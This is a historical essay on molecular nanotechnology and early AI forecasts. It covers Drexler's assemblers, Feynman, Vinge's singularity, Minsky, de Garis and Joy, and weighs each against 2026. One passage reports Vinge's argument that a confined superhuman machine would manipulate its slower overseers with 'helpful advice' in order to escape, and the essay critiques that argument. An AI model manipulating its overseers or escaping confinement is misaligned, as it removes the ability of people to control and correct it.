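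Simulations can be much larger than the maps. In November 2025, American and Japanese researchers presented a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, that ran on the supercomputer Fugaku. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai had already used about 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion much simpler neurons, as many as a human brain has. The Fudan team took the broad connections between brain regions from scans but assigned the connections between individual neurons statistically, so the model does not contain anyone's memories.

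## Eric Drexler and molecular machines

In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) proposed using molecular devices to examine a frozen brain in layers as thin as one atom and then repair the damage from freezing. This method would be much finer than that of the teams that map brains today, who cut dead tissue into thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Drexler had other uses in mind for molecular machines, which could also build more machines. Von Neumann had already worked out how a machine could copy itself, and the physicist Richard Feynman had suggested how people might build very small factories.

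### A machine that copies itself

From 1948, von Neumann lectured on a machine that would float among loose parts, pick out the ones it needed and build a copy of itself. It could not easily do this by examining its own parts, because examining them might disturb them. It could follow a written plan instead, but then the copy would need the plan too. A complete plan for the copy would therefore have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end.

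Von Neumann avoided this by using the plan in two ways. The machine has a builder, which carries out any plan it receives, and a copier, which duplicates a plan without carrying it out. A controller runs the builder, then the copier, and puts the copy into the new machine. The plan describes only these three parts, so it never has to describe itself. If the copier makes a mistake, later generations inherit it, so such machines could evolve.

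Biologists later found that cells do much the same. Ribosomes build proteins by following instructions that come from DNA, while other molecules copy the DNA without following its instructions. Programmers ran a modified version of von Neumann's design on a computer in 1995, but nobody has built a physical machine that makes all its own parts from raw materials. Some 3D printers can print many of their own plastic parts, but not their motors or chips.

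### Feynman's tiny factories

In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, a talk he gave in California in December 1959, Feynman (1960) asked how far people could shrink ordinary machines. A worker would move a set of levers, and mechanical hands a quarter of normal size would copy the movements. The worker would use those hands to make smaller tools and then hands a sixteenth of normal size, and so on. After six steps the hands would be 1/4,096 of normal size, and if their number grew tenfold at each step, there would be a million of them. Feynman pictured a billion lathes at about 1/4,000 of normal size. Because volume shrinks with the cube of length, they would need only 10⁹ ÷ 4,000³, or about 1.6%, of the material in one ordinary lathe.

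He expected that the worker would have to improve the accuracy of the tools at every step, and that molecular attraction would make a tiny nut stick to its bolt. But he saw nothing in the laws of physics to prevent arranging single atoms, as long as the result was chemically stable.

Feynman also thought computers could "make judgments" if they had millions of times as many elements. No computer in 1959 could recognise a face from different angles. Phones now can, using chips with several hundred thousand times as many transistors as a large computer had then. Chipmakers reached that scale by projecting patterns with light, rather than by using the small mechanical hands Feynman had described.

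Feynman offered two prizes of $1,000, and neither winner needed his method. According to Engineering & Science's *Tiny Tale Gets Grand* (1986), William McLellan won the first in 1960 with an electric motor less than half a millimetre across. He built it during his lunch hours over two and a half months, using a microscope, a watchmaker's lathe and a toothpick. Tom Newman, a Stanford student, won the second in 1985 by using an electron beam to write the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities* in a square about six thousandths of a millimetre wide.

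Hardly anyone read the talk at first, although people often describe it as the origin of nanotechnology. Toumey (2005), in *Apostolic Succession*, found seven citations of it in scientific journals before 1980. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer did not know of it when they invented the scanning tunnelling microscope, which detects single atoms with a fine needle. Drexler had formed his own ideas before he came across a mention of the talk while preparing his 1981 paper.

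### Drexler's route to the assembler

Drexler wanted to build machines from molecules instead of shrinking large machines to molecular size. Cells already contain molecular motors, pumps, cables and clamps. In his plan, people would first learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes, then combine them into machines that hold molecules in position and make them react. Those machines would use harder materials to build a second generation that could work without water and in extreme heat or cold.

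In 1981 chemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold, but Drexler argued that they could still design one. He reasoned that natural proteins had evolved to work, not to fold predictably, and that a designer could choose sequences whose folds were easier to predict. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, 10⁶⁰⁰ would still be available. That calculation does not show how to find a good sequence, but chemists already knew some rules for making a fold more stable.

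Drexler was right that chemists could design proteins before they could reliably predict how natural ones fold. By 1988 they had designed a small protein, alpha-4, that was two to five times as stable as typical natural proteins of its size. Reliable prediction of natural folds came only in 2020, with DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold. The biochemist Carl Pabo told Toumey that Drexler's paper had been a key motivation for his work on protein design.

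Drexler argued that a sceptic who denied the whole route was feasible would have to show that people could never design proteins, that proteins could not form complex machines, or that such machines could not build the second generation. This is a fair argument about what is possible, but it gives little basis for predicting timing, since each step could still take fifty years.

Drexler described the assembler for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986), in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). A device reads a tape and moves a tiny arm, conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm presses each one into place, where it bonds. Some enzymes process almost a million molecules a second, and Drexler expected an assembler to work at that rate. An assembler of a billion atoms could then copy itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the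 same, there would be 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, after ten hours. Freitas and Merkle point out that Drexler did not think assemblers could build everything, although people often call his proposal a "universal assembler".

Drexler made the technical case for molecular machines in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Heat makes molecules shake, which could cause a molecular arm to miss the atom it is meant to reach. The typical error in the position of the arm's tip is √(kT/s), where kT is the thermal energy (4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature) and s is the arm's stiffness. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the error is about 0.02 nanometres, while neighbouring atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart. A stiff enough arm could therefore usually reach the right atom.

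*Nanosystems* also moved from free-floating assemblers towards a factory with fixed machinery. Small machines would join molecules into blocks, larger ones would join the blocks, and so on. Drexler calculated that if each stage joined a thousand pieces, it would take about ten stages to build a car from molecules. Ten such stages can combine 10³⁰ pieces, which is more than the roughly 10²⁸ atoms in a car.

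The computer Drexler designed, which nobody has built, uses sliding rods instead of electric currents because he could calculate the rods' behaviour more reliably. Self-Aware Systems (2007) gives its performance as a billion calculations a second, in a cube 400 nanometres wide that uses 60 billionths of a watt. At that efficiency, one kilowatt would run about 17 billion of these computers, and their combined speed would be nearly eight times that of LineShine, the leading supercomputer of 2026.

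### Thinking machines the size of a sugar lump

In a chapter of *Engines of Creation* on artificial intelligence, Drexler distinguished "social" AI, which would converse with people, from "technical" AI, which would design things. He thought technical AI would matter more for the pace of technology, because automated engineers could develop new machines far faster than people could. As early evidence, he described EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had helped design a new chip component and a fleet that won a war-game tournament.

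Drexler thought that if programmers could not work out how to write a humanlike mind, engineers could copy the brain's structure without fully understanding it. Because signals travel through nerves at less than 100 metres a second and through electronic circuits about a million times faster, he concluded that brainlike hardware would think about a million times as fast as a person. Assemblers could pack this hardware into less than a cubic centimetre, and the shorter distances would make it about ten million times as fast as a person.

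The arithmetic is correct. A signal at 100 metres a second takes 1.1 milliseconds to cross a brain 11 centimetres wide. At 100 million metres a second, it would cross a one-centimetre device in a tenth of a nanosecond, which is 11 million times faster. Even at a million times human speed, a year's thinking would take 32 seconds.

But signal speed gives only an upper limit. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a copy that ran a million times as fast and used the same energy per operation would need 20 megawatts in the space of a sugar lump. It would have to be far more efficient than a brain, or run far more slowly than that.

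Today's AI systems are much less than a million times as fast as people. Their switches are millions of times faster than nerve cells, but each chip has to do the work of many artificial nerve cells. A chatbot that writes 100 words a second is 40 times as fast as ordinary speech. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that a superintelligent machine on existing hardware would probably be at least 10,000 times as fast as people, which is a hundredth of Drexler's lower figure.

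Drexler described a sequence in which engineering programs with limited abilities would help people design the first assemblers, which would then build much better computers for more capable AI. He thought humanlike AI could be developed without assemblers, but he expected them to make it far easier and faster.

### The dates

Drexler was reluctant to predict when the assembler would arrive. In *Engines of Creation* he placed it in the next hundred years and wrote only that developing it would "take years". He did guess that machines that could repair and revive people preserved after death would take three to ten decades to develop, which means between 2016 and 2086. In *Unbounding the Future* (1991), written with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, he called the timetable unpredictable. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of that book, says that whether nanotechnology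 takes ten, fifty or a hundred years depends on what people choose to work on.

Drexler was more definite in October 1995, when *Wired* magazine asked him and four other specialists to predict the year of the first molecular assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley answered 2000, Robert Birge 2005, J. Storrs Hall 2010, Drexler 2015 and Donald Brenner 2025. All five dates have passed without an assembler. The five were not a random sample of chemists, and *Wired* asked for single years, so nobody can tell how confident they were. Smalley's answer is the most surprising, because he soon became the best-known critic of the idea.

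### Hopes and fears

Drexler hoped that machines able to repair cells would cure nearly all diseases and greatly extend life. He also thought that replicating machines and resources from space would make people more than a thousand times as wealthy. Another supporter's article in MIT Technology Review, *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, suggested that materials more than 50 times as strong as steel for their weight could make a 100-pound Cadillac possible. None of this has happened. Medicine has improved a great deal since 1986, but mainly through drugs, vaccines and gene therapies.

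Drexler thought the dangers were about as great as the benefits, and called the technology more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He warned that tough replicators could escape, outcompete living things and consume the biosphere within days, an accident that became known as "gray goo". He was at least as worried about deliberate misuse. A government with assemblers and AI could build huge numbers of weapons, and would no longer need its people as workers or soldiers. He wanted democracies to develop the technology first, using sealed laboratories and building defensive machines to find and destroy dangerous replicators.

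The calculation behind gray goo assumes unlimited materials and energy. At one doubling every 1,000 seconds, the replicators would outweigh the Earth in about 38 hours, but they would run short of both long before that. Bacteria can double in 20 minutes and have not covered the planet, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. A new kind of replicator might have no natural enemies, but it would have to find its own fuel and parts in the wild, which is much harder than using purified chemicals in a tank.

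Drexler later gave up the idea that manufacturing needed free-living replicators. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that fixed factories would be more efficient and could not replicate out of control, since they would depend on special materials and outside instructions. They argued that someone would have to design a runaway replicator on purpose, with great effort and little gain. They considered cheap, powerful, non-replicating weapons a more pressing danger.

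By then the original fear had spread widely, especially after the computer scientist Bill Joy repeated it in *Wired* in 2000. In a letter for the anniversary edition of his book, Drexler blamed a misreading of its "replicating assemblers" for making molecular manufacturing a taboo subject in the United States for a decade. Elsewhere he said that leaders of the government's nanotechnology programme dismissed the idea because they feared a public backlash. But the scientists who answered Toumey had other reasons for avoiding Drexler's ideas. Donald Eigler, who first used the scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange single atoms, said that every practising scientist he knew considered Drexler's contributions "wrong at best, dangerous at worse".

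### The dispute with Richard Smalley

Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. According to Toumey, Smalley credited *Engines of Creation* with interesting him in nanotechnology and used to give copies to decision-makers at his university. In 2001 he attacked the idea of the assembler in *Scientific American*, and in December 2003 he and Drexler exchanged letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*.

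Smalley first argued that a single assembler would be too slow to be useful. Even if it placed a billion atoms a second, it would take 19 million years to place 6 × 10²³ of them, the number in 12 grams of carbon. Useful production would therefore need vast numbers of assemblers, which would have to build one another. Drexler accepted this, and had proposed repeated doubling of the number of assemblers as the solution.

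Smalley's next two objections concerned the arm. A chemical reaction involves two atoms and perhaps a dozen others around them, and an assembler would need many "fingers" to control them all. Because the fingers are also made of atoms, there would not be enough room for them. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger strongly enough to be lifted may not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot, and the ordinary forces between atoms would complete the reaction. Enzymes and ribosomes already position molecules this way without controlling every atom separately.

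Smalley made his best argument in response to this reply. If assemblers work like enzymes, he wrote, they need water, and chemistry in water cannot make steel, copper or silicon chips. If they work without water, something else has to guide the reaction, and pushing two molecules together does not make them react as the designer wants. Drexler answered that a machine could guide reactions in a vacuum through position and force, by holding molecules in an orientation they would rarely reach by chance. Smalley was wrong to suggest that enzymes must work in water, because chemists had known since the 1980s that some work in organic solvents. But he was right that examples from biology did not establish the most important step, a general set of reactions for building hard materials in dry conditions.

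Experiments have since weakened the objections about fat and sticky fingers. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee used a microscope tip to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to a chosen iron atom. In 2003 a Japanese team used mechanical force to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put another in its place. But a few reactions on carefully chosen surfaces fall far short of a factory that makes billions of products with hardly any errors.

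Smalley also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories of self-replicating robots, a complaint that had no bearing on whether the forecast was true.

*A Matter of Size* (2006), a US National Research Council study requested by Congress, found that people could calculate what molecular manufacturing systems might do, but that the systems' reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee did not call molecular manufacturing impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experiments. This was a better conclusion than either man's, since the evidence in 2006 did not justify Smalley's certainty that assemblers were impossible or Drexler's confidence that they would work.

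### What exists in 2026

Nobody has built an assembler. Several technologies can do part of its work, as the table shows.

| Technology | What it can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope tips | Move single atoms on a surface. A Dutch team stored a kilobyte of data this way in 2016 | Speed and solid three-dimensional products |
| Atoms placed in silicon | Put phosphorus atoms at chosen sites. An Australian company reported an 11-qubit quantum processor in 2025 | Products other than specialised electronics |
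| DNA machines | Grip, join and copy small DNA structures | Stiffness, and materials other than DNA |
| Ribosome-like molecules | Join a few amino acids in a set order | Speed and a reusable program |
| Designed proteins | Bind chosen targets, speed up reactions and form cages or rotors | Programmable control and a power supply |

The ribosome-like molecule that David Leigh's group at Manchester reported in 2013 is probably the closest to Drexler's description. A ring moves along a track, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them. Each bond takes about 12 hours, whereas a ribosome makes 15 to 20 a second, and the ring destroys the track's program as it goes. In 2023 researchers at New York University reported DNA robots about 100 nanometres wide that could assemble copies of themselves. But the researchers had to supply prepared pieces of DNA and drive each round with changes in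 temperature and ultraviolet light.

Protein design has advanced much further. In 2009 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, already thought a newly designed protein had confirmed his 1981 proposal. David Baker won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins, and designers now use AI to produce thousands of candidates for one task. This confirms only the first step of Drexler's route, because 45 years after his paper no protein machine can build the second generation of machines.

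### AI without assemblers

Capable AI arrived first, and on ordinary chips. In his 1981 paper, Drexler thought a cube a tenth of a micrometre wide could hold one bit or perform one logic operation, so a layer of such cubes would have 10 billion elements per square centimetre. Nvidia's Blackwell processors have about 13 billion transistors per square centimetre. Drexler also wanted to stack 100,000 such layers in each centimetre of height. Chipmakers cannot do this, but capable AI was possible without it.

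If humanlike AI had needed molecular hardware, as some forecasts assumed, it would still be far away. Drexler's forecast of automated engineering looks better now that AI systems write software and design proteins. Some people who warn about AI have reversed his sequence and expect a superintelligent machine to invent molecular manufacturing. That is possible, but the need for experiments could slow it down, just as it could slow Good's intelligence explosion.

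Drexler has moved much of his attention to AI. EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* describes Comprehensive AI Services as his main recent research. He argues that advanced AI can develop as a collection of services for particular tasks, rather than as a single agent with its own long-term goals. He has also become more cautious about the assembler. Contrary Research quotes him in 2022 as saying that people were still building tools to build the tools that would build the tools they needed.

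## The singularity and robot successors, 1993 to 2005

Drexler thought people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. The American mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge also expected such machines soon, but thought neither safeguard would work. He popularised the name "singularity" for their arrival. Between 1993 and 2005, other scientists argued about whether people should welcome machines that might replace them.

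### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a definite value, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled their conversation about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, remarked that von Neumann still seemed to mean ordinary progress, and instead used the word for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee.

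Vinge adopted Good's argument that intelligent machines would design better ones, and expected each step to take less time than the last. Suppose machines first need ten years to double their ability, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 years. Physical limits would stop real machines well short of infinite ability, but Vinge's forecast only requires machines so far beyond people that past experience is no guide to what they will do.

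### Vinge's four routes

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising it within the next thirty. Vinge relied mainly on Moravec's hardware trend. He listed four ways such intelligence could arise, and the first three depended on better computers.

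| Route | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computers become "awake" and more intelligent than people | AI beats nearly everyone at some intellectual work but not all of it, and nobody has shown that it is conscious |
| A large network and its users "wake up" as one superhuman mind | Billions of people are online, but nothing suggests that the internet has a mind |
| People and computers become so closely linked that the users count as superhuman | AI greatly extends what some experts can do, mostly through a screen |
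| Biologists improve the human intellect | Some companies offer to select embryos partly for predicted intelligence, with a likely gain of a few IQ points |

The third route is hard to score. Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard, a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture with an AI system might already count as superhuman. But the mathematician can't foresee or control events any better than other people, so this is not the break in history that Vinge described.

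Vinge called this route intelligence amplification and thought it probably easier than building AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people. Among other projects, he suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Organisers did this from 1998, and in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament that also included grandmasters with computers. The partnership came first, as Vinge expected, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

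He also thought a direct link to the brain would be very useful to stroke patients even at 100 bits a second. Today's implants have proved useful at far lower rates.

### The signs he expected

Vinge expected automation to replace people in increasingly high-level work until the old forecasts of technological unemployment came true. AI now does skilled work in programming and mathematics, but mass unemployment has not followed. He also thought radical ideas, which had once taken decades to become familiar, were becoming familiar in about eighteen months. He admitted that he might be losing his imagination with age, and nobody has a good way to measure how quickly ideas become familiar.

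His prediction about the order of events was better. He thought the software would be hard to develop, so intelligent machines would probably appear only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. By Moravec's estimate, the fastest supercomputer became more powerful than the brain in 2005, 17 years before the release of ChatGPT.

Vinge also wrote that if the singularity were not coming, people would see computer performance begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate enough of the work of designing more complicated chips. People would have very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up".

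Something similar happened around 2005, when the clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising quickly. But the main cause was heat, and chipmakers kept increasing total computing power by putting more processors on each chip. The stalled clock speeds were therefore not yet a good reason to abandon Vinge's forecast.

He thought performance might level off if each nerve cell did far more computing than most researchers assumed. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants expected hardware to match the brain in 10 to 40 years, but a minority thought the largest computers of the time might be ten billion times too slow. If that minority was right, even the leading supercomputer of 2026 is hundreds of times too slow. Yet AI has learned to converse and prove theorems, so those abilities do not seem to depend on matching everything a nerve cell does.

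Vinge predicted in his paper's abstract that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023. No machine had surpassed general human intelligence by then. His longer forecast runs to the end of 2030, and AI progress since 1993 has made it look much more reasonable than most forecasts from that time.

### Why Vinge expected people to lose control

Vinge thought that confining a superhuman machine would fail. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over what felt like years, the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would lead to escape. Vinge also expected built-in rules to fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competitors would build one without them. He argued that laws against superhuman machines would only ensure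 that somebody else got them first.

The prison argument assumes that the machine wants to get out, which Vinge did not show. His argument about competition doesn't depend on that assumption and is the stronger of the two. But competition doesn't always lead companies to break safety rules. Airlines compete fiercely and still obey them, partly because customers avoid airlines whose planes crash. The argument works best where the danger falls mainly on people who aren't customers, or where a company gets no second chance.

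He did not think speed alone would make a machine profoundly superhuman. He argued that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years of its own time would probably never reach a human insight. He thought most writers imagined superintelligence as a fast human mind and so underestimated how strange it might be.

Vinge considered human extinction possible but not necessarily the worst outcome, because people treat some animals in ways worse than killing them. He recalled Good's rule that we should treat our inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us, though he could no longer trace its source. Most of his friends did not believe in the rule, since a superior being would gain nothing obvious by following it.

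### Minsky's mind children

Marvin Minsky, co-author of *Perceptrons*, was far more cheerful about being replaced. In the *Scientific American* article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) argued that human bodies and brains limit what people can become, so people should replace both.

Minsky began with average lifespan, which had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, while the maximum seemed to have stayed near 115. Jeanne Calment of France was already 119 when the article appeared. She died at 122 in 1997, and nobody is known to have lived longer since, so he was roughly right that better health care had not raised the maximum much.

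Minsky took his estimate of memory from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who had reviewed experiments in which people studied text, pictures and music and were later tested on them. Nobody learned and retained more than about 2 bits a second for long. Learning at that rate for 12 hours a day over 100 years would give 2 × 43,200 × 365 × 100, or about 3.2 billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. Von Neumann's estimate was almost 90 billion times as high. Minsky expected that in about a decade one chip would hold a lifetime's memories, and by 2005 chips could hold that many bits.

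Landauer's experiments measured what people could show on a test, so the total may leave out much of what a person knows about faces, places or how to ride a bicycle. Minsky saw no reason why such skills should need much more memory, but he admitted that nobody had a well-founded estimate.

He expected surgeons to replace worn-out organs first. Exchanging a whole brain would not work, because the patient's knowledge and identity would go with the old one. Engineers would instead add devices to the brain, perhaps through millions of tiny electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins its two halves. Eventually they would replace every part of the brain. They would need to copy only enough of what each part does to reproduce its important effects on the others.

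The work would need machines like Drexler's assemblers. If a brain had a trillion parts, a million machines that each built a thousand parts a second could finish in about 17 minutes. If the first machine took a week to copy itself and every copy did the same, there would be a billion in 30 weeks. Both calculations are correct, but nobody has built the first machine, and nobody knows which details of a brain can safely be left out.

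Minsky borrowed Moravec's term "mind children" for the machines that would follow humans. Robots would inherit the Earth, he wrote, "but they will be our children". He dismissed philosophers who thought machines would always lack some vital spark. In his view, people think well because they have several ways of representing a problem and can switch when one fails. He thought anyone who saw a machine do this would certainly consider it conscious. Today's AI models often abandon a failed approach and try another, but most people who watch them do it are not convinced that they are conscious.

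### Objections to robot successors

When Minsky presented these ideas to several audiences, at least three-quarters of the listeners felt that human lives were already long enough. They expected to be bored or to outlive their friends. His scientist friends mostly disagreed, because they had problems that could take centuries to work on. He took one objection more seriously, that old people have to die so that young ones can clear away worn-out ideas. He answered that people were approaching the limits of their intelligence, so a new generation with the same kind of brain could not go much further.

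Minsky's evidence for such limits was weak. He asked whether Einstein was a better scientist than Archimedes, but Einstein could explain far more, partly because each generation starts from what the last one learned. Even if Minsky was right about the limits, his answer does not address the problem of powerful people who never retire.

Another objection is that the person who chose a longer life might not survive to enjoy it. Vinge thought that a mind would seem like a repeating tape after a few thousand years unless it grew, but that if it did grow, it might eventually have little sympathy for the person it had once been. Minsky wanted such growth and did not discuss this risk.

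He did ask who should decide how many mind children to make and what they should be like, and found no existing ethical system that could answer. This is a serious gap in his case, because people who build a species of superior machines are choosing for everyone else, unlike people who replace only their own brains. Calling the machines children doesn't give anyone that right, and the comparison is weak because parents don't usually expect their children to drive them out of existence.

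### De Garis's billion-neuron brain

The Australian researcher Hugo de Garis tried to build one of these successors. In 1993, he began an eight-year project called CAM-Brain at the ATR research laboratories near Kyoto, Japan. *"CAM-BRAIN" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (de Garis, 1996) set a target of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. He thought such a brain would be too complicated for anyone to design, so he planned to evolve it.

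He used a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and its neighbours' states. Signals travelled along trails of cells and made them grow, turn or split. Where trails met, they formed connections between artificial neurons. A computer ran many sets of growth instructions, tested the resulting circuits, and kept and recombined the instructions that produced the best ones. Ashby had proposed the same combination of random variety and a test of success.

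The CAM-8, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology computer for running cellular automata, took up to 69 minutes to evolve one circuit, so an insect-like brain with 10,000 circuits would have taken about 480 days. The team therefore designed a faster machine with reconfigurable chips, which software can rewire. In *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) described circuits, or "modules", in blocks of 24 × 24 × 24 cells. With at most one neuron for every 12 cells, a block had room for 1,152 neurons, and about 32,000 blocks gave a maximum of roughly 40 million. This was 4% of the original target of a billion, although de Garis and his colleagues wrote that the target was still within reach. They planned to use the first such brain to control a robot kitten called Robokoneko.

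The machine could evolve a module in seconds, but its modules did very simple things, such as halving a number or producing a wave. People still had to decide what each module should do and how to connect them all. If an engineer needed half an hour to specify each one, 32,000 would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Nobody knew which 32,000 functions would together produce a kitten's behaviour, let alone a person's.

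The project ended before anyone could find out. De Garis moved in 2000 to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels that bought one of the machines for $500,000. The science fiction writer Broderick (2002) forwarded de Garis's own account to a mailing list in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. According to this account, the machine often cut off the power in Starlab's old building. It worked in a new building, but Starlab had not paid the full price, and the engineer who had built the machine switched it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis had seen the machine running for only about a month. He blamed both the engineer and Starlab's chief executive, but the account doesn't include their versions.

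The business failure was bad luck, but the brain would probably have disappointed him anyway. His method evolved circuits using one score for each whole circuit, while backpropagation calculates how to change every connection. AI researchers eventually used backpropagation to build networks with far more than a billion connections. De Garis had also forecast that brain building would rank with oil and cars among the world's top industries in twenty years, by about 2016. AI did become an enormous industry, but some years later and without his method.

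### A war over godlike machines

De Garis feared the machines he hoped to build. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he had already predicted that the main political question of the twenty-first century would be which species should dominate the planet. He called a machine far more intelligent than people an "artilect", short for artificial intellect, and asked for a world conference on the subject.

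De Garis later divided humanity into three camps. "Cosmists" would want to build artilects, "Terrans" would want to prevent it, and "Cyborgs" would want to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains, much as Warwick recommended. He expected a war between Cosmists and Terrans late in the century that would kill billions. In his 2005 book *The Artilect War* he argued both sides but concluded that he was a Cosmist.

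De Garis rejected the film plot in which machines attack people, because he thought people would become alarmed long before machines were intelligent enough to attack. In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he expected political parties to form on each side, followed by sabotage, assassinations and perhaps world war.

He based his forecast of the number of deaths partly on extending a graph of deaths in major wars over two centuries. This is weak evidence, because the Second World War killed some 70 million people or more and no war in the eight decades since has come close. A handful of very different wars is also too little data to project a trend safely for a hundred years. His argument about motives is better, since people who believed that a rival group was about to cause human extinction might well think violence justified.

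### Joy's call to give up research

The computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, began to worry after meeting Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired*, Joy (2000) warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because all three might produce things that copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which explodes once. He also feared that individuals with the right knowledge could misuse these technologies, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities.

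Joy expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030, which is 20 doublings in 30 years. He thought this would make intelligent robots possible, and that it was only a small step from one such robot to a robot species. He quoted Moravec, who compared humans facing such robots to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after more competitive mammals arrived from the north. In a free market, robot industries would bid up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford to live, though governments could tax the robots to support them. Joy rejected the idea that such robots would be our children in any sense, and doubted that a person copied into a machine would still be human.

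He also found some merit in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski described two possible futures. In one, people come to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would be suicide. In the other, a tiny elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else.

Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which meant giving up technologies that were too dangerous and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He didn't trust defensive technologies such as Drexler's shield against dangerous replicators, which might attack the living world by mistake, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. Joy's model was the US decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the 1972 and 1993 international treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder for commercial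 technologies. Inspectors would need access to company secrets, and engineers would need an ethical code and the courage to report violations.

The 1972 treaty is a poor model for this. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for almost twenty years, and the treaty still has no inspection system. A better example came in December 2024, when 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards the technology, called for a halt to work on creating "mirror" bacteria. These would be built from mirror images of life's usual molecules and might escape immune defences. They were probably at least a decade away and had few commercial uses, so giving them up was relatively easy. Giving up advanced AI would be much harder, because companies already earn a great deal from it.

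Joy thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers was likely within 20 years, but it had not come by 2020. He also expected circuits made from single molecules to become very profitable by 2010, but they did not.

### Brown and Duguid's reply

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the social researcher Paul Duguid replied within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They accused Joy of "tunnel vision" because he followed the technology and left out the people who would resist, regulate or redirect it. They compared him with the futurists of the 1950s who predicted a nuclear power plant in every home. They wrote that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the first step made all the others easy.

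Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, developed the argument with more cases. Experts in 1974 had predicted about 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but there were only about 100. Malthus had calculated that population would grow 256-fold in two centuries while food production grew only ninefold. Population grew sixfold, and food production kept pace. Replicators also depend on their surroundings. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, and people can organise against a less deadly one. They warned that exaggerated fears also do harm, since Malthus's calculation helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor.

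Their account of nanotechnology has held up well. They thought useful systems were probably decades away because nobody had a detailed plan for turning simulations into working devices. Their confidence that protest could stop a technology was less justified. They pointed to the collapse of support for genetically modified crops, but farmers planted about 44 million hectares of them in 2000 and more than 200 million in 2023. Protest kept most of these crops out of Europe but didn't stop them elsewhere.

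Brown and Duguid were also wrong to be so reassured by the weakness of AI. They thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language skills or common sense of a five-year-old. At a robotics conference in 2000, experts rated the chance that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale from zero to five. Machines now use language far better than any five-year-old, although they have not displaced humanity. Their main argument depends on people having time to respond, not on machines staying weak. A nuclear plant takes years to build in full view of its neighbours, whereas a company can release a new AI model to millions of people in a day.

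### The disputes over AI in 2026

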